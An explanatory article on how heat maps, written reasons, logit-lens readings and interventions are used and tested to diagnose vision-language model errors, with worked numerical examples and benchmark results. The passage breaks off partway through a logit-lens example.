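# Using explanation methods to diagnose and improve vision-language models

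## Vision-language models and what it means to explain them

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that processes images and text together, either to match the two or to answer in text. People use VLMs to search photo collections, caption pictures, read documents and answer questions about a scene. VLMs make characteristic mistakes, such as reporting a fork on a table that has none, or calling a green banana yellow because bananas are usually yellow. Researchers have built many tools, known as explanation methods, to look for the causes of these errors, which an accuracy score doesn't show.

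A developer can use explanation methods to look for the cause of a failure and then decide whether to change the training data, the training objective, the model's weights or how it generates text. The model sometimes improves, but it is harder to show that the explanation contributed, because extra training alone can raise a score.

### Two kinds of model

CLIP-type models match images with text. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, introduced CLIP, the model that gives the type its name. It has two encoders, one for images and one for text, and each turns its input into a single vector. The match between an image vector u and a text vector v is their cosine similarity:

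cos(u, v) = u · v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Cosine similarity equals 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. CLIP learned from 400 million image-caption pairs. At each training step, the model takes a batch of N pairs and computes all N × N similarities. The loss pushes the similarities of the N true pairs up and those of the mismatched pairs down. To classify an image, a developer writes one caption per class ("a photo of a landbird", "a photo of a waterbird") and picks the caption whose vector is closest to the image's. A CLIP-type model outputs similarity scores rather than text, so explaining the model means explaining those scores.

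A generative VLM produces its answer as text. *A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models* (Lin, Basu and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual design as an image encoder, a language model and a bridge between them, often called the projector. The image encoder is often the image half of a CLIP-type model. For example, the Qwen team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes an encoder that starts from SigLIP-2, a later CLIP-type model, and is trained further.

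### One image and one question

An example input to a vision-language model is a photograph of a green banana on a wooden table, with the question "What colour is the banana?" *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports the numbers below for Gemma 3, an open-weight model from Google.

The image enters at 896 × 896 pixels. The encoder cuts it into patches of 14 × 14 pixels, which makes a grid of 64 × 64, or 4,096 patches, and computes a vector for each. Averaging neighbouring vectors shrinks the grid to 16 × 16. A linear projection then brings each of the 256 remaining vectors to the width of the language model's word vectors, producing the image tokens. Each token covers a square of 56 × 56 pixels, so a method that scores whole image tokens cannot localise anything more finely than that. Tokens also don't correspond exactly to their squares, because the encoder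 mixes information between patches. A token for a piece of table may carry information about a banana beside it.

Qwen3-VL uses a small two-layer network to merge each 2 × 2 block of encoder features into one token. It also adds features from three depths of the encoder directly to the first three layers of the language model. In the set-up of *CoVeR* (2026), one picture becomes 729 image tokens in LLaVA-OneVision-7B, 391 in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 300 in Qwen3-VL-8B.

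The question arrives as text tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) describes how Qwen2.5-VL puts image vectors into the language model's context like the vector of any other token. The language model then processes the image and text vectors as one sequence, using the same weights for both.

That sequence passes through a stack of layers, 34 of them in the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3. Each token has a running vector, the residual stream, and each layer adds to it. In simplified form:

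new state = old state + output of the attention heads + output of a feed-forward network

The feed-forward network processes each token separately, so only the attention heads move information between tokens. A head computes a query vector q for the current token and a key vector k for every token it may draw on. It turns the products q · k into weights that sum to 1, then adds up the content of those tokens in proportion to the weights. If a head at the token "banana" puts 0.4 of its weight on the image tokens of the fruit, information about the fruit's colour can reach that text token.

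After the last layer, the model multiplies the state of the final token by an output matrix to get one score, or logit, for every entry in the vocabulary. A softmax turns the logits z into probabilities, p(w) = exp(z_w) / Σ exp(z_v). Suppose the correct answer is "green", but "green" has a logit of 11 and "yellow" a logit of 12. Then "yellow" is about 2.7 times as probable, and the model will probably answer wrongly even though much of its computation supported the right word. The model appends the word it has chosen and repeats the process for the next one. Each prediction therefore depends on the image tokens, the question and the words already written, as *Vision Verification Enhanced Fusion of VLMs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) sets out. An answer is grounded if it rests on the relevant part of the image. The language prior is the answer the model would favour from the text alone,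 which is "yellow" in this example.

Some current models only partly fit this description. According to *Ovis-Embedding* (2026), the Qwen3.5 models use ordinary full attention in only one layer out of four, or six of the 24 layers in the 2-billion-parameter version. The other layers use linear attention, which folds earlier tokens into a running summary and does not directly produce a table of attention weights. Explanation methods that read these tables therefore have far fewer layers to use in these models.

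### Heat maps, written reasons, readings and interventions

*Explainability for Vision Foundation Models* (Kazmierczak, Berthier et al., 2025) defines an explanation broadly, as the information a model provides to make clear how it works. For VLMs, this information takes four main forms.

- A heat map scores each image region by its supposed importance to the answer.
- Written reasons are text that the model itself generates to justify or work out its answer.
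- Readings of internal states decode what the vectors inside the model contain, for instance with a simple classifier (a linear probe) or with the model's own output layer (the logit lens).
- Interventions change an internal state and record what happens to the output; ablation switches a part off, activation patching copies a state in from another run, and steering adds a chosen direction.

Intervening on a model's attention heads can change what it reports seeing. *Investigating The Functional Roles of Attention Heads in Vision Language Models* (2025) describes a model that is given a picture of soup and a sandwich and asked which food is best for a cold. Without intervention, the model answers soup. After the researchers intervene on a set of heads that they associate with high-level vision, it reports that the only food in the picture is a sandwich.

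For diagnosis, it matters whether a method only reads a model's internal state or also intervenes on it. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) classes probes and attention analysis as correlational, unlike methods that test causes. A probe may recover the banana's colour from a layer even if the rest of the network never uses that information. Interventions can also mislead. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) explains that a network often has several routes to the same output, so when an experimenter blocks one, another can take over. Removing an attention head may therefore change nothing even if the head was contributing to the output.

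Nearly all of these methods need access to a model's weights and internal states. The evidence therefore comes mostly from open-weight models such as LLaVA, Qwen-VL and Gemma, and much less from the proprietary models that most people use.

### When an explanation deserves credit

Four things must hold before an explanation can take credit for an improvement:

1. The explanation is faithful. It reports what the model used, as opposed to what looks plausible to a person.
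2. It points to a cause of the failure, and not to something that merely accompanies it.
3. The change acts on that cause.
4. The gain exceeds that of a matched control, which is the same change made without the explanation's information.

An invented case shows how easily each can fail. A developer tests a model on 100 questions about the colour of fruit, and it gets 60 right. On the wrong answers, the heat map is bright over the table and dim over the fruit. The developer concludes that the model gives the fruit too little weight, pays annotators to draw boxes around the fruit in a few thousand training images, and fine-tunes the model with an extra loss that increases attention inside the boxes. The score rises to 75, so the heat map appears to have helped.

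But the heat map may have had little to do with how the model computed its answer. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, whose title refers to a brain-imaging study that found apparent "emotional" activity in a dead fish, collects similar results, showing that heat maps can still look plausible after researchers replace a network's weights with random ones. In the fruit example, the encoder could have spread information about the banana's colour into the table tokens, so the map could highlight the table even if the model used the banana. A fair first test would be to paint out the fruit, then an equal area of table, and compare the effects on the answer.

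Even if the map passes and the model really does draw little on the fruit's tokens when it answers, low attention may not be why it answers "yellow". The colour may have reached the text in an earlier layer and been outweighed by the language prior, as in the example with logits of 11 and 12. *RL Teaches VLMs Where to Attend but Not How to Perceive* (2026) describes a related finding, known as "seeing but not believing", in which VLMs pick up the relevant visual cue internally but fail to make full use of it.

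A repair based on a correct diagnosis can also work for a different reason. Perhaps the images with boxes happen to include many green bananas, and fine-tuning on them weakened the prior while the shift in attention did nothing. The best-known warning comes from a study of GPT-J, a text-only model. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) took 652 facts that GPT-J could complete correctly. They measured which layers carried each fact by copying internal states from a clean run into a run with a corrupted input. They then edited the fact at various layers and recorded how well each edit took. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in editing success, and adding the measured location of the fact raised this only to 94.8%. The edits often worked very well, but knowing where a fact was stored gave almost no help in choosing where to edit it.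 This result may not carry over to VLMs or to other kinds of repair, but it shows that the claim to have found the right place and the claim to have repaired the model by changing it need separate tests.

Finally, the developer could repeat the procedure with boxes of the same size in random positions. If the model then scores 73, only 2 of the 15 points came from knowing where the fruit was. With 100 questions, each score has a sampling error of about 4 points, so even those 2 may be noise.

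The appropriate matched control depends on the change being tested. For attention supervision, it is supervision on random regions; for head removal, it is removing the same number of random heads, preferably from the same layers; and for a new training set, it is plain fine-tuning on the same number of examples. For steering, it is a random direction of matching strength. *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) shows why strength matters. When added with enough force, random directions had modest success at turning a count of one into zero or a "yes" into a "no", changes that can result simply from damaging the model's internal states. The researchers therefore kept the meaningful directions below the strength at which random ones began to work.

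Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) propose nearly the same four conditions in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*. They ask that an explanation identify components with a causal role, that the target behaviour change while unrelated behaviour stays intact, and that the result beat standard alternatives such as prompting and fine-tuning. They object that researchers too often compare explanation methods only with one another. Beating a standard alternative is a different test from beating a matched random control, since a method could pass the second and still lose to a better prompt. The explanation would then contain real information but would not be needed to change the behaviour.

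A change that fails the control can still be useful. The developer with the fruit model can keep the 75 points, but the result with random boxes affects the decision whether to pay for more annotation.

### How researchers score the improvement

Accuracy on multiple-choice visual questions is the share of correct answers. Free-text answers need a more tolerant measure. *Visual question answering* (2025) points out that exact matching would reject "dog" where the answer key has "dogs". *VQA* (2015), which introduced a widely used benchmark, collected ten human answers per question and scored a model's answer as min(n / 3, 1), where n is the number of people who gave that answer.

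CHAIR measures how often a model mentions hallucinated objects, which are objects that the image does not contain. *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) defined two versions over 80 common object categories. CHAIR_i is the number of hallucinated objects divided by the number of all objects mentioned. CHAIR_s is the share of captions (originally single sentences) with at least one hallucinated object. Lower is better in both, but the scores depend heavily on how much a model writes. *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) reports that LLaVA's CHAIR_s was 32.7% when prompted for "a short caption" and 62.7% when prompted for "a brief description", which produced longer captions. A method can thus lower CHAIR by making the model write less. *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations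 in Large Vision Language Models* (2025) therefore also reports recall, the share of objects in the image that the caption mentions.

Li and colleagues proposed POPE as a steadier alternative. It asks yes-or-no questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?", half of them about objects that are present. The absent objects are chosen at random (random), from those most frequent across the dataset (popular), or from those that often appear together with the objects in the image (adversarial). Accuracy should be read alongside the share of "yes" answers. In the random setting, LLaVA correctly identified 99.8% of the objects that were present but had an overall accuracy of only 54.4%, because it answered "yes" to 95% of all questions.

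*Worst-group accuracy* is a model's lowest accuracy on any of the groups into which the test set is split. It exposes spurious correlations, cues that predict the label in the training data but aren't part of what the label means. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built the standard example, Waterbirds, by pasting photographs of birds onto backgrounds of land or water. Most waterbirds in the training set appear over water, and only 56 of its 4,795 images show one on land. An ordinary image classifier reached 97.3% accuracy on average and 60.0% in its worst group.

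## Heat maps and written reasons as evidence about a model

Heat maps and written reasons are usually the first explanations a developer looks at, because anyone can read them without knowing how the network works. In the fruit example, a heat map that was bright over the table led to a costly annotation project. Before relying on a map for such a decision, a developer needs to know how the software computed it and how well it predicts the model's behaviour.

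### Computing a heat map

The simplest heat map displays the model's own attention weights. For one attention head, the weight on token i is

a_i = exp(q · k_i / √d) / Σ_j exp(q · k_j / √d)

Here q is the query vector of the token that is producing the answer, and d is the dimension of the query and key vectors. The software arranges the weights of the image tokens in a grid and colours each cell according to its weight. A developer has to pick a head and a layer, or average over several. Attention rollout avoids this choice by multiplying the attention matrices of successive layers to estimate how information could travel from each patch to the answer.

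An attention weight doesn't show what content the head copies or what later layers do with it. *AnswerMap* (2026), which introduces a heat-map method of the same name, lists further problems: much of the attention in VLMs goes to "sink" tokens unrelated to the question, and image tokens receive very little attention in deep layers. Attention can also favour image borders, and this bias matters more when attention is used as a training target.

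Gradient methods measure how much the output score S would change if an internal value changed slightly. In a generative VLM, S might be the logit of "green"; in a CLIP-type model it is the cosine similarity between image and text. Grad-CAM, which researchers designed for image classifiers in 2017, takes the values A_ic of channel c at position i in some layer and computes

w_c = (1/N) Σ_i ∂S/∂A_ic

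H_i = ReLU(Σ_c w_c A_ic)

The weight w_c is the average gradient of channel c over all N positions. The heat H_i is the ReLU of the weighted sum of the channels at position i. The ReLU sets negative sums to zero, so only regions that raise the score stay visible.

Grad-CAM fits CLIP badly. CLIP's image encoder adds a class token to the image patches, and only this token's final state goes into the image vector. The patch tokens of the last layer have no effect on the score, so their gradients are zero and Grad-CAM has to use an earlier layer. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Grad-ECLIP*, found that the resulting maps highlighted many unrelated points. Their own method looks at the last attention layer, where the class token collects a content vector v_i from every patch:

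H_i = ReLU(Σ_c w_c λ_i v_ic)

The channel weight w_c is now the gradient of the similarity with respect to the class token's attention output. The position weight λ_i is the match between the class token's query and the patch's key, rescaled to between 0 and 1. Suppose two channels have weights 2 and −1. A patch of banana has content (0.5, 0.1) and λ = 1, so its heat is 2 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.1 = 0.9. A patch of table has content (0.2, 0.6) and λ = 0.4, so its sum is 0.4 × (0.4 − 0.6) = −0.08, which the ReLU sets to 0.

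Grad-ECLIP departs from CLIP's own computation in two places. CLIP sets the position weights with a softmax, but this made the weights so sparse that most of the map went dark, so Grad-ECLIP replaces the softmax with the rescaled match. It also runs the attention layer with one head instead of several. The map therefore explains a slightly altered model, and only a test on the original can show whether the changes matter.

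Perturbation methods treat the model as a black box. Occlusion covers one region at a time and records the loss in the probability p of the answer y:

H_i = p(y | full image) − p(y | image without region i)

RISE, another perturbation method, covers random sets of regions and gives each region the average score of the runs in which it was visible. These methods need no access to the model's weights, but they are slow. On a grid of 8 × 8 regions, occlusion takes 65 runs of the model, and according to *AnswerMap*, RISE takes 4,000 to 8,000 runs per map.

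A heat map from any of these families can suggest a hypothesis. In one example from Zhao and colleagues, the map for "banana" highlighted the yellow areas in a photograph and a coloured drawing, but the curved outline in a pencil sketch. They infer that CLIP relies more on colour than on shape for this word. If so, CLIP should match a green banana to the word less well, which a developer could check by recolouring photographs.

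### A deletion test with numbers

Faithfulness tests compare a heat map with the model's behaviour. If the map correctly ranks the regions the model used, removing the top-ranked regions should quickly worsen the answer, and adding them to a blank image should quickly restore it.

Another model, shown the same photograph of the green banana, answers correctly and gives "green" a probability of 0.90. The picture is divided into four regions: fruit, table, window and wall. With all four blanked, the probability is 0.20, based on the question alone. Map A ranks the regions fruit, table, window, wall, while Map B ranks them table, wall, window, fruit. The invented figures below give the probability of "green" after each step.

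| Step | Map A, deleting | Map B, deleting | Map A, inserting | Map B, inserting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.26 |
| 3 | 0.22 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Average | 0.24 | 0.65 | 0.83 | 0.42 |

A faithful map has a low deletion average and a high insertion average. Subtracting the deletion average from the insertion average gives 0.59 for map A and −0.23 for map B, so map A is more faithful. The test doesn't require a person to judge where the model should look.

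Zhao and colleagues ran this test on CLIP with the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs. They removed or restored 0.5% of the pixels at each of 100 steps and averaged CLIP's classification accuracy. The insertion score minus the deletion score was 0.137 for Grad-ECLIP, −0.074 for Grad-CAM and −0.134 for raw attention. Without the position weight λ, Grad-ECLIP scored 0.118, so the altered weight made the map more faithful.

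Grad-CAM and raw attention scored below zero, but a random ranking would too. The test stops when half of the pixels have changed, and until then the deletion images always show more of the picture than the insertion images. The comparison doesn't include a random ranking, so the negative scores don't show that either method did worse than chance.

The same experiments show that a map can outline an object well without being the most faithful. CLIPSurgery, a method that compares each patch with the text, overlapped more with hand-drawn object outlines than Grad-ECLIP did (0.35 against 0.29). But it spread nearly equal heat over the whole object, which didn't single out the pixels that mattered most, so its average on the deletion test was worse (0.312 against 0.246).

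### Why blanking a region can mislead

Photographs rarely contain grey or black squares, so the model may react to the square as well as to the loss of what was behind it. A fair test therefore also blanks random regions of the same size. *AnswerMap* reports this comparison for Qwen3-VL-4B. The researchers took questions the model had answered correctly, greyed out the eight highest-ranked cells of an 8 × 8 grid and asked again. TextVQA contains questions about text in photographs, and GQA contains questions about objects and their relations.

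| Cells removed | Answers changed, TextVQA | Answers changed, GQA |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked by AnswerMap | 53.4% | 22.4% |
| Ranked by occlusion | 48.8% | 18.2% |
| Ranked by gradient-weighted attention | 36.8% | 17.1% |
| Ranked by attention, best layer | 18.8% | 3.0% |
| Ranked by attention rollout | 9.5% | 3.4% |
| Random | 8.2% | 4.5% |

On GQA, removing the regions with the most attention changed no more answers than removing random regions. Gradient-weighted attention did much better than plain attention on both datasets, so not every attention-based map has this problem. Blurring the regions instead of greying them out gave almost the same results on TextVQA, so the fill colour probably had little effect.

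Redundant evidence causes a different error. Suppose the photograph contains two green bananas, and the model gives "green" a probability of 0.90 with both visible, 0.89 with the left one hidden, 0.88 with the right one hidden and 0.20 with both hidden. Occlusion scores the bananas at 0.01 and 0.02, although hiding both lowers the probability by 0.70. The heat map is almost blank, and a developer could wrongly conclude that the model had guessed from the language prior.

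*AnswerMap* tries to avoid this error by showing the model each part of the image alone. The software cuts the picture into K horizontal and K vertical bands, shows each band separately and asks whether the thing in question is in it. The heat of a cell is the product of the two probabilities of "yes":

M_ij = p_i(row) × p_j(column)

If the row through the banana gets 0.9 and the column gets 0.8, the cell where they cross gets their product, 0.72. An 8 × 8 map needs 16 runs instead of 65. The method uses only the probabilities of two output words, so the researchers could also apply it to GPT-6 Sol, a proprietary model, through its public interface.

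Showing bands has its own drawbacks. If there are bananas in two opposite corners, multiplying the row and column scores also highlights the other two corners, because a high-scoring row crosses a high-scoring column there. A narrow band also leaves out context needed for questions such as "Which fruit is largest?" More fundamentally, the map records the model's answers to new questions about bands of the image, and the model may have reached its original answer in some other way. The case for taking the map seriously therefore rests on the deletion results.

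Methods that hide parts of the image also don't measure the influence of the text. In *Tracing the Evidence*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied methods that rank image tokens and words together, and found that existing ones rank image tokens very low. In one example, a model correctly counted two dogs, yet two recent methods put no image patch among the ten most important tokens. Most of the ten were option letters, punctuation and words from the question. A developer who trusted that ranking would conclude that the model ignores the image.

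Heat maps can miss relevant parts of an image, partly because the image can affect the answer indirectly, through the words of a model's step-by-step reasoning. In a picture of an officer, a method that traced only direct influence on the answer ranked the officer's cap 164th among 176 image patches. Following the strongest single path moved the cap to 51st, and adding up all paths through the intermediate words moved it to second.

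Yuan and colleagues then set the balance between image and text by experiment. They mask all the image tokens, all the text tokens, and both, and record the drop D in the log-probability of the response. The image's share of the credit is

φ_image = ½ (D_image + D_both − D_text)

and the formula for the text swaps the two. With drops of 3 for the image, 5 for the text and 6 for both, the image gets 2 units of credit and the text 4. The software rescales the image scores until they make up a third of the total. On Qwen3-VL-8B and the reasoning benchmark MMStar, the full method, called VTRACE, brought the deletion score for image patches down to 0.352, where the best earlier method had 0.384 and the weakest 0.463. The order within the image thus improved too, which rescaling alone could not have achieved.

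### MedGround-Bench

A stricter test would use examples where someone already knows which region the model relied on. Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2026) built such a set, MedGround-Bench, in *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models*. They took three collections of chest X-rays in which experts had drawn boxes around each abnormality, and turned each abnormality into the question "Is there evidence of [finding] in the image?" They then filtered the questions in three steps for each of six open-weight models.

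1. They kept a question only if the model answered it correctly.
2. An image editor removed the finding from inside the box and filled in healthy tissue. They kept the question only if the model's answer flipped.
3. The editor altered everything outside the box. They kept the question only if the answer stayed the same.

For the questions that remain, the boxed region is necessary to the model's answer. The set contains 1,880 cases in which a model answered directly and 2,060 in which it first reasoned step by step. Xiong and colleagues ran 11 existing heat-map methods on these cases, turned each map into boxes and measured their overlap with the experts' boxes as intersection over union (IoU). IoU is the area that both sets of boxes cover divided by the area that either covers, so 100% means that the boxes coincide. The results below are for direct answers, averaged over the six models.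 They cover eight of the 11 methods and MedFocus, which the researchers developed themselves.

| Method | ImaGenome | VinDR-CXR | PadChest-GR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | 2.7% | 0.7% | 2.8% |
| Best single attention head | 15.9% | 6.9% | 14.3% |
| Grad-CAM | 34.5% | 8.5% | 20.3% |
| Gradient-weighted attention | 39.2% | 7.7% | 22.7% |
| Integrated gradients | 11.7% | 9.4% | 13.1% |
| Asking the model for coordinates | 8.2% | 2.5% | 7.6% |
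| Occlusion | 22.2% | 13.6% | 20.6% |
| RISE | 19.2% | 10.1% | 16.8% |
| MedFocus | 54.3% | 14.9% | 33.0% |

(Integrated gradients adds up the gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one.)

No existing method was consistently faithful. Even gradient-weighted attention's 39.2% is less impressive than it looks. On ImaGenome, its boxes contained 99.9% of the experts' region, but that region made up only 39.3% of their area. A method that always marked most of the picture would produce similar figures.

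The conversion into boxes explains some of the low scores. By default it kept only the hottest tenth of each map, which is too little when a finding fills both lungs. The researchers tuned the cut-off for three of the methods on separate questions. Across all direct-answer cases, this raised the best attention head from 14.0% to 25.3%, integrated gradients from 13.2% to 26.4%, and occlusion from 20.4% to 25.8%. All three then scored about the same as gradient-weighted attention, which averages 26% over the same cases. RISE was also at a disadvantage because it used 64 random masks per image instead of the usual thousands.

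MedFocus works with named parts of the body instead of pixels. It starts from a normal X-ray on which 11 regions are already outlined, such as the left lung and the outline of the heart. An algorithm finds the cheapest way to shift the brightness of that image until it approximately matches the patient's, and carries the outlines along. MedFocus then blacks out the box around each region, and around a few pairs such as both lungs, and adds up the loss over the words of the model's original answer:

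Δ_c = Σ_t max(0, log p(y_t | image) − log p(y_t | image without region c))

MedFocus uses the region with the largest Δ as the explanation. If no region lowers the probability of the answer by more than a quarter, it marks the entire image.

As a matched control, the researchers also blacked out a box the same size as the chosen region on the opposite side of the image. Blacking out the chosen region lowered the average probability of the original answer to 0.22, while the control box lowered it to 0.57, so the choice of region mattered. The control box also had some effect, perhaps because of the black square itself, or because the opposite side of a chest X-ray is often the other lung and may show the same disease.

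MedFocus did best on ImaGenome, where it had an advantage because its 11 regions come from that collection's own annotation scheme. On VinDR-CXR, which has smaller boxes, it beat occlusion by only 1.2 points (14.9% against 13.6%), and a smaller share of the area it marked was correct (16% against 22%). It can mark only the lung that contains a small nodule, not the nodule itself. These results are good evidence that occlusion works better with sensible regions, but it is unclear how far this extends to photographs, which have no standard anatomy.

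The filter discarded most of the correct answers. Only about 1% to 20% of the questions passed, depending on the model and the collection. Gemma 3 4B answered 85% of the ImaGenome questions correctly, but only 3% of the questions passed all three steps. Every question is about a finding that is present, so the correct answer is always "yes", and a model that tends to answer "yes" would score well without using the boxed region. Some of the discarded answers may still have been based on the image, for example on a sign outside the box. Either way, a correct answer is weak evidence that a model used the same part of the image as the expert.

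MedGround-Bench's main limit for diagnosing models is that it contains no wrong answers. Xiong and colleagues left them out because nobody can say in advance which region of an image a mistaken answer came from. But a developer who wants to repair a model looks at heat maps of its mistakes. The benchmark doesn't measure how good those heat maps are, though there is little reason to trust a method on wrong answers if it fails on correct ones.

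### Replacing attention weights with noise

If attention maps explain answers, changing the attention weights should change the answers. In 2019, researchers found that very different weights could lead to the same prediction in text-only models, which raised doubts about whether attention maps explain answers. In *Large Vision–Language Models Get Lost in Attention*, Xi, Tian and colleagues (2026) examined the same question for VLMs. They replaced the learned weights in selected heads and layers with one of three preset patterns: the image encoder's attention map, a measure of how much edge and colour variation each patch contains, or random noise.

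Overwriting about 30% of the heads in layers 1 to 27 of Qwen2.5-VL-7B with noise hardly changed its accuracy. Accuracy rose from 86.5% to 87.5% on POPE, the test for hallucinated objects. It stayed at 51.8% on MMMU, a set of college-level questions, and fell from 63.3% to 62.9% on the mathematics benchmark MathVista. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, noise in layers 18 to 23 lowered accuracy on RealWorldQA, a set of everyday scenes, only from 47.7% to 47.6%.

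This result depended on the choice of heads and layers. The researchers chose them by trying several ranges on VMC-Bench, one of the seven benchmarks in their main results, so small gains on it may partly reflect the selection. Noise in other ranges could sharply reduce accuracy. In LLaVA-OneVision-7B, noise in all heads of the last seven layers cut VMC-Bench accuracy from 66.8% to 30.1%. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, noise in layers 2 to 13 cut it from 48.7% to 30.5%. Qwen2.5-VL-7B lost only about 3 points with noise in all heads of layers 1 to 27, but MM-Eureka-Qwen-7B, a fine-tuned version of it, dropped to 15%.

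These results are a reason to distrust any heat map drawn from a replaceable head. If random weights work as well as the learned ones, the pattern in the learned weights can't be what made the answers right. A map that averages all heads mixes such patterns with those of heads that matter, which may be one reason averaged maps do poorly in deletion tests.

The untouched heads still moved information from image to text, and the steep losses in early layers suggest that much of that transfer happens there. Other heads may also have made up for the damaged ones. The results therefore don't show that attention is useless or that every attention map is wrong. Individual answers can change while accuracy stays the same, because a model can get one question newly right and another newly wrong. A developer who wants to use a particular head's map can overwrite that head's weights for the question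 at hand and see whether the answer changes.

Xi and colleagues also argue that VLMs attend to the wrong places. They compared 100 right answers with 100 wrong ones and found that 13.1% of the strong attention links between image patches touched the object in question when the model answered correctly, and 4.2% when it answered wrongly. This is suggestive, but the measure doesn't adjust for the size of the object. Small objects take up fewer patches, so fewer links touch them, and they are also harder to recognise. The share could therefore be lower for wrong answers because they more often involved small objects.

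### Testing written reasons

Many VLMs will give a written reason for an answer if asked. A reason such as "The banana is green because its peel is green" cites a feature of the image, so a developer can test the reason by changing that feature. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (Ding, Ramadwar and colleagues, 2026) automates this test. A language model extracts the visual features cited in the reason, an image editor changes one of them, and another program checks that the change is mainly in the intended area. The VLM is then asked the same question about the edited image, and a language model grades its new answer and reason.

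In one example, a VLM recognised a racket and gave its stringed surface as the reason. The editor replaced the strings with a solid surface like a paddle's. The VLM repeated its answer and again cited the strings.

An unchanged answer is not always a failure. If a model recognises a car by its headlights, tyres and windscreen, it should still recognise the car without headlights, but its new reason must no longer mention them. The judge therefore gives one mark for an answer that fits the edited image and another for a reason that does. A test counts as passed only if both are right:

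consistency = answer mark × reason mark, each 0 or 1

Ding and colleagues ran the test on 300 pairs of images and questions about everyday scenes, driving, and objects in three-dimensional space. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model from Google, did best of the six VLMs, passing 60% of the tests, while the others passed 44% to 57%. After a single edit, the answers fitted the new image in 58% to 71% of cases and the reasons did in 46% to 62%, so a model sometimes corrected its answer but still cited a feature that the edit had removed. Every model did worst on the questions about three-dimensional space, with pass rates of 22% to 43%.

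Two annotators who checked the automatic scoring agreed with each other in 88 of 100 cases, and the automatic verdict matched theirs in 83 of those 88. The choice of judge had more influence. Replacing a Qwen judge with GPT-5.2 lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's pass rate from about 60% to about 54%, a shift as large as many of the differences between the VLMs. The check on the edits was also lenient, accepting images even when up to 30% of the pixels outside the target had changed.

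A failed test has at least two possible causes. The VLM may have generated its reason without using the image, or it may have used the image but missed the edit. A direct question can help separate them. If the VLM correctly answers no to "Does this racket have strings?" but still cites strings as its reason for saying "racket", the reason is a rationalisation. If it answers yes, the fault lies in perception or in a strong expectation that rackets have strings, and asking for better explanations won't help. Passing is weaker evidence than failing because, as Ding and colleagues point out, it means only that these particular edits revealed no inconsistency.

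The edited images may also be useful as harder training examples. In a small trial on 48 driving scenes, Qwen3-VL-8B counted a vehicle's wheel axles correctly in 69.0% of the original images and 34.5% of the edited ones. The researchers fine-tuned the model on this material, but they did not measure whether its reasons became more faithful or whether equally hard images from another source would have worked just as well.

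### Whether explanations help people

A faithful explanation is of little use if its reader draws the wrong conclusion. User studies often test for this with forward simulation, in which participants predict what a model will do, with and without its explanations, and researchers compare their accuracy.

Zhao and colleagues showed 34 participants ten images, each with two captions, and asked them to guess which caption CLIP would score higher. For the first five images, participants saw only the image and captions. For the last five, they also saw the Grad-ECLIP map for each caption, with the important words marked. Accuracy rose from 67.6% on the first five to 80.0% on the last five, or about 0.6 more correct guesses per person.

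This is encouraging, but learning could also explain the result. Everyone worked without explanations first and with them second, and saw examples of captions with CLIP's scores before each half. By the second half they had more practice and had seen more of CLIP's behaviour. The researchers chose this order so that the explanations wouldn't influence the guesses made without them. They also varied which images appeared in which half, which rules out a difference in image difficulty but not an effect of learning. The reported p-value of 0.032 comes from a one-sided test; the usual two-sided test on the same figures gives about 0.066.

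A matched control group would be more informative than a larger sample. This group could see maps in the same style that belong to other images, or no maps but the same number of extra examples. If it improved as much, the gain would have come from practice. The task also differs from a developer's work, which is to find out why a model fails and what to change. Choosing the caption that CLIP prefers requires a sense of how the model usually behaves. To test whether heat maps help with a developer's work, researchers could train models with known faults, give the heat maps to half of the participants and only the models' answers to the other half, and count how many faults each group finds.

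## Finding where inside the model a wrong answer arises

A heat map can show which part of an image influenced an answer, but not at which stage of the computation the answer went wrong. Suppose a model receives a picture of a blue banana with the question "What colour is the banana?" and answers "yellow". Either the colour never reached the language model in a usable form, or it did but was outweighed by the language prior, the model's learned expectation that bananas are yellow. The first problem calls for a better image encoder, while the second calls for a change in the language model or in how it generates text.

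The usual tools for telling these faults apart are the logit lens, linear probes and activation patching. Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026) used them in *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* to study ten VLMs with 7 to 72 billion parameters. Their pictures came from Visual-Counterfact, a dataset in which 493 pictures show an object in an unusual colour and 727 reverse the usual sizes of two objects. Each altered picture has an ordinary counterpart, such as a yellow banana. The figures below are for colour, because the size results are less reliable. The models' preferences became erratic when the question changed from "bigger" to "smaller".

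### Reading the layers with the logit lens

The logit lens takes the output matrix that turns a model's final state into logits and applies it to the state after an earlier layer ℓ:

z_ℓ(w) = LN(h_ℓ) · W_w

Here h_ℓ is the state of the final token after layer ℓ, LN is the model's own final normalisation, and W_w is the row of the output matrix for word w. The result is roughly the answer the model would give if it stopped at that layer. These invented readings come from a model with 32 layers:

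| Layer | Logit of "blue" | Logit of "yellow" |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 | 5 |
| 16 | 6 | 8 |
| 22 | 10 | 9 |
| 32 | 11 | 12 |

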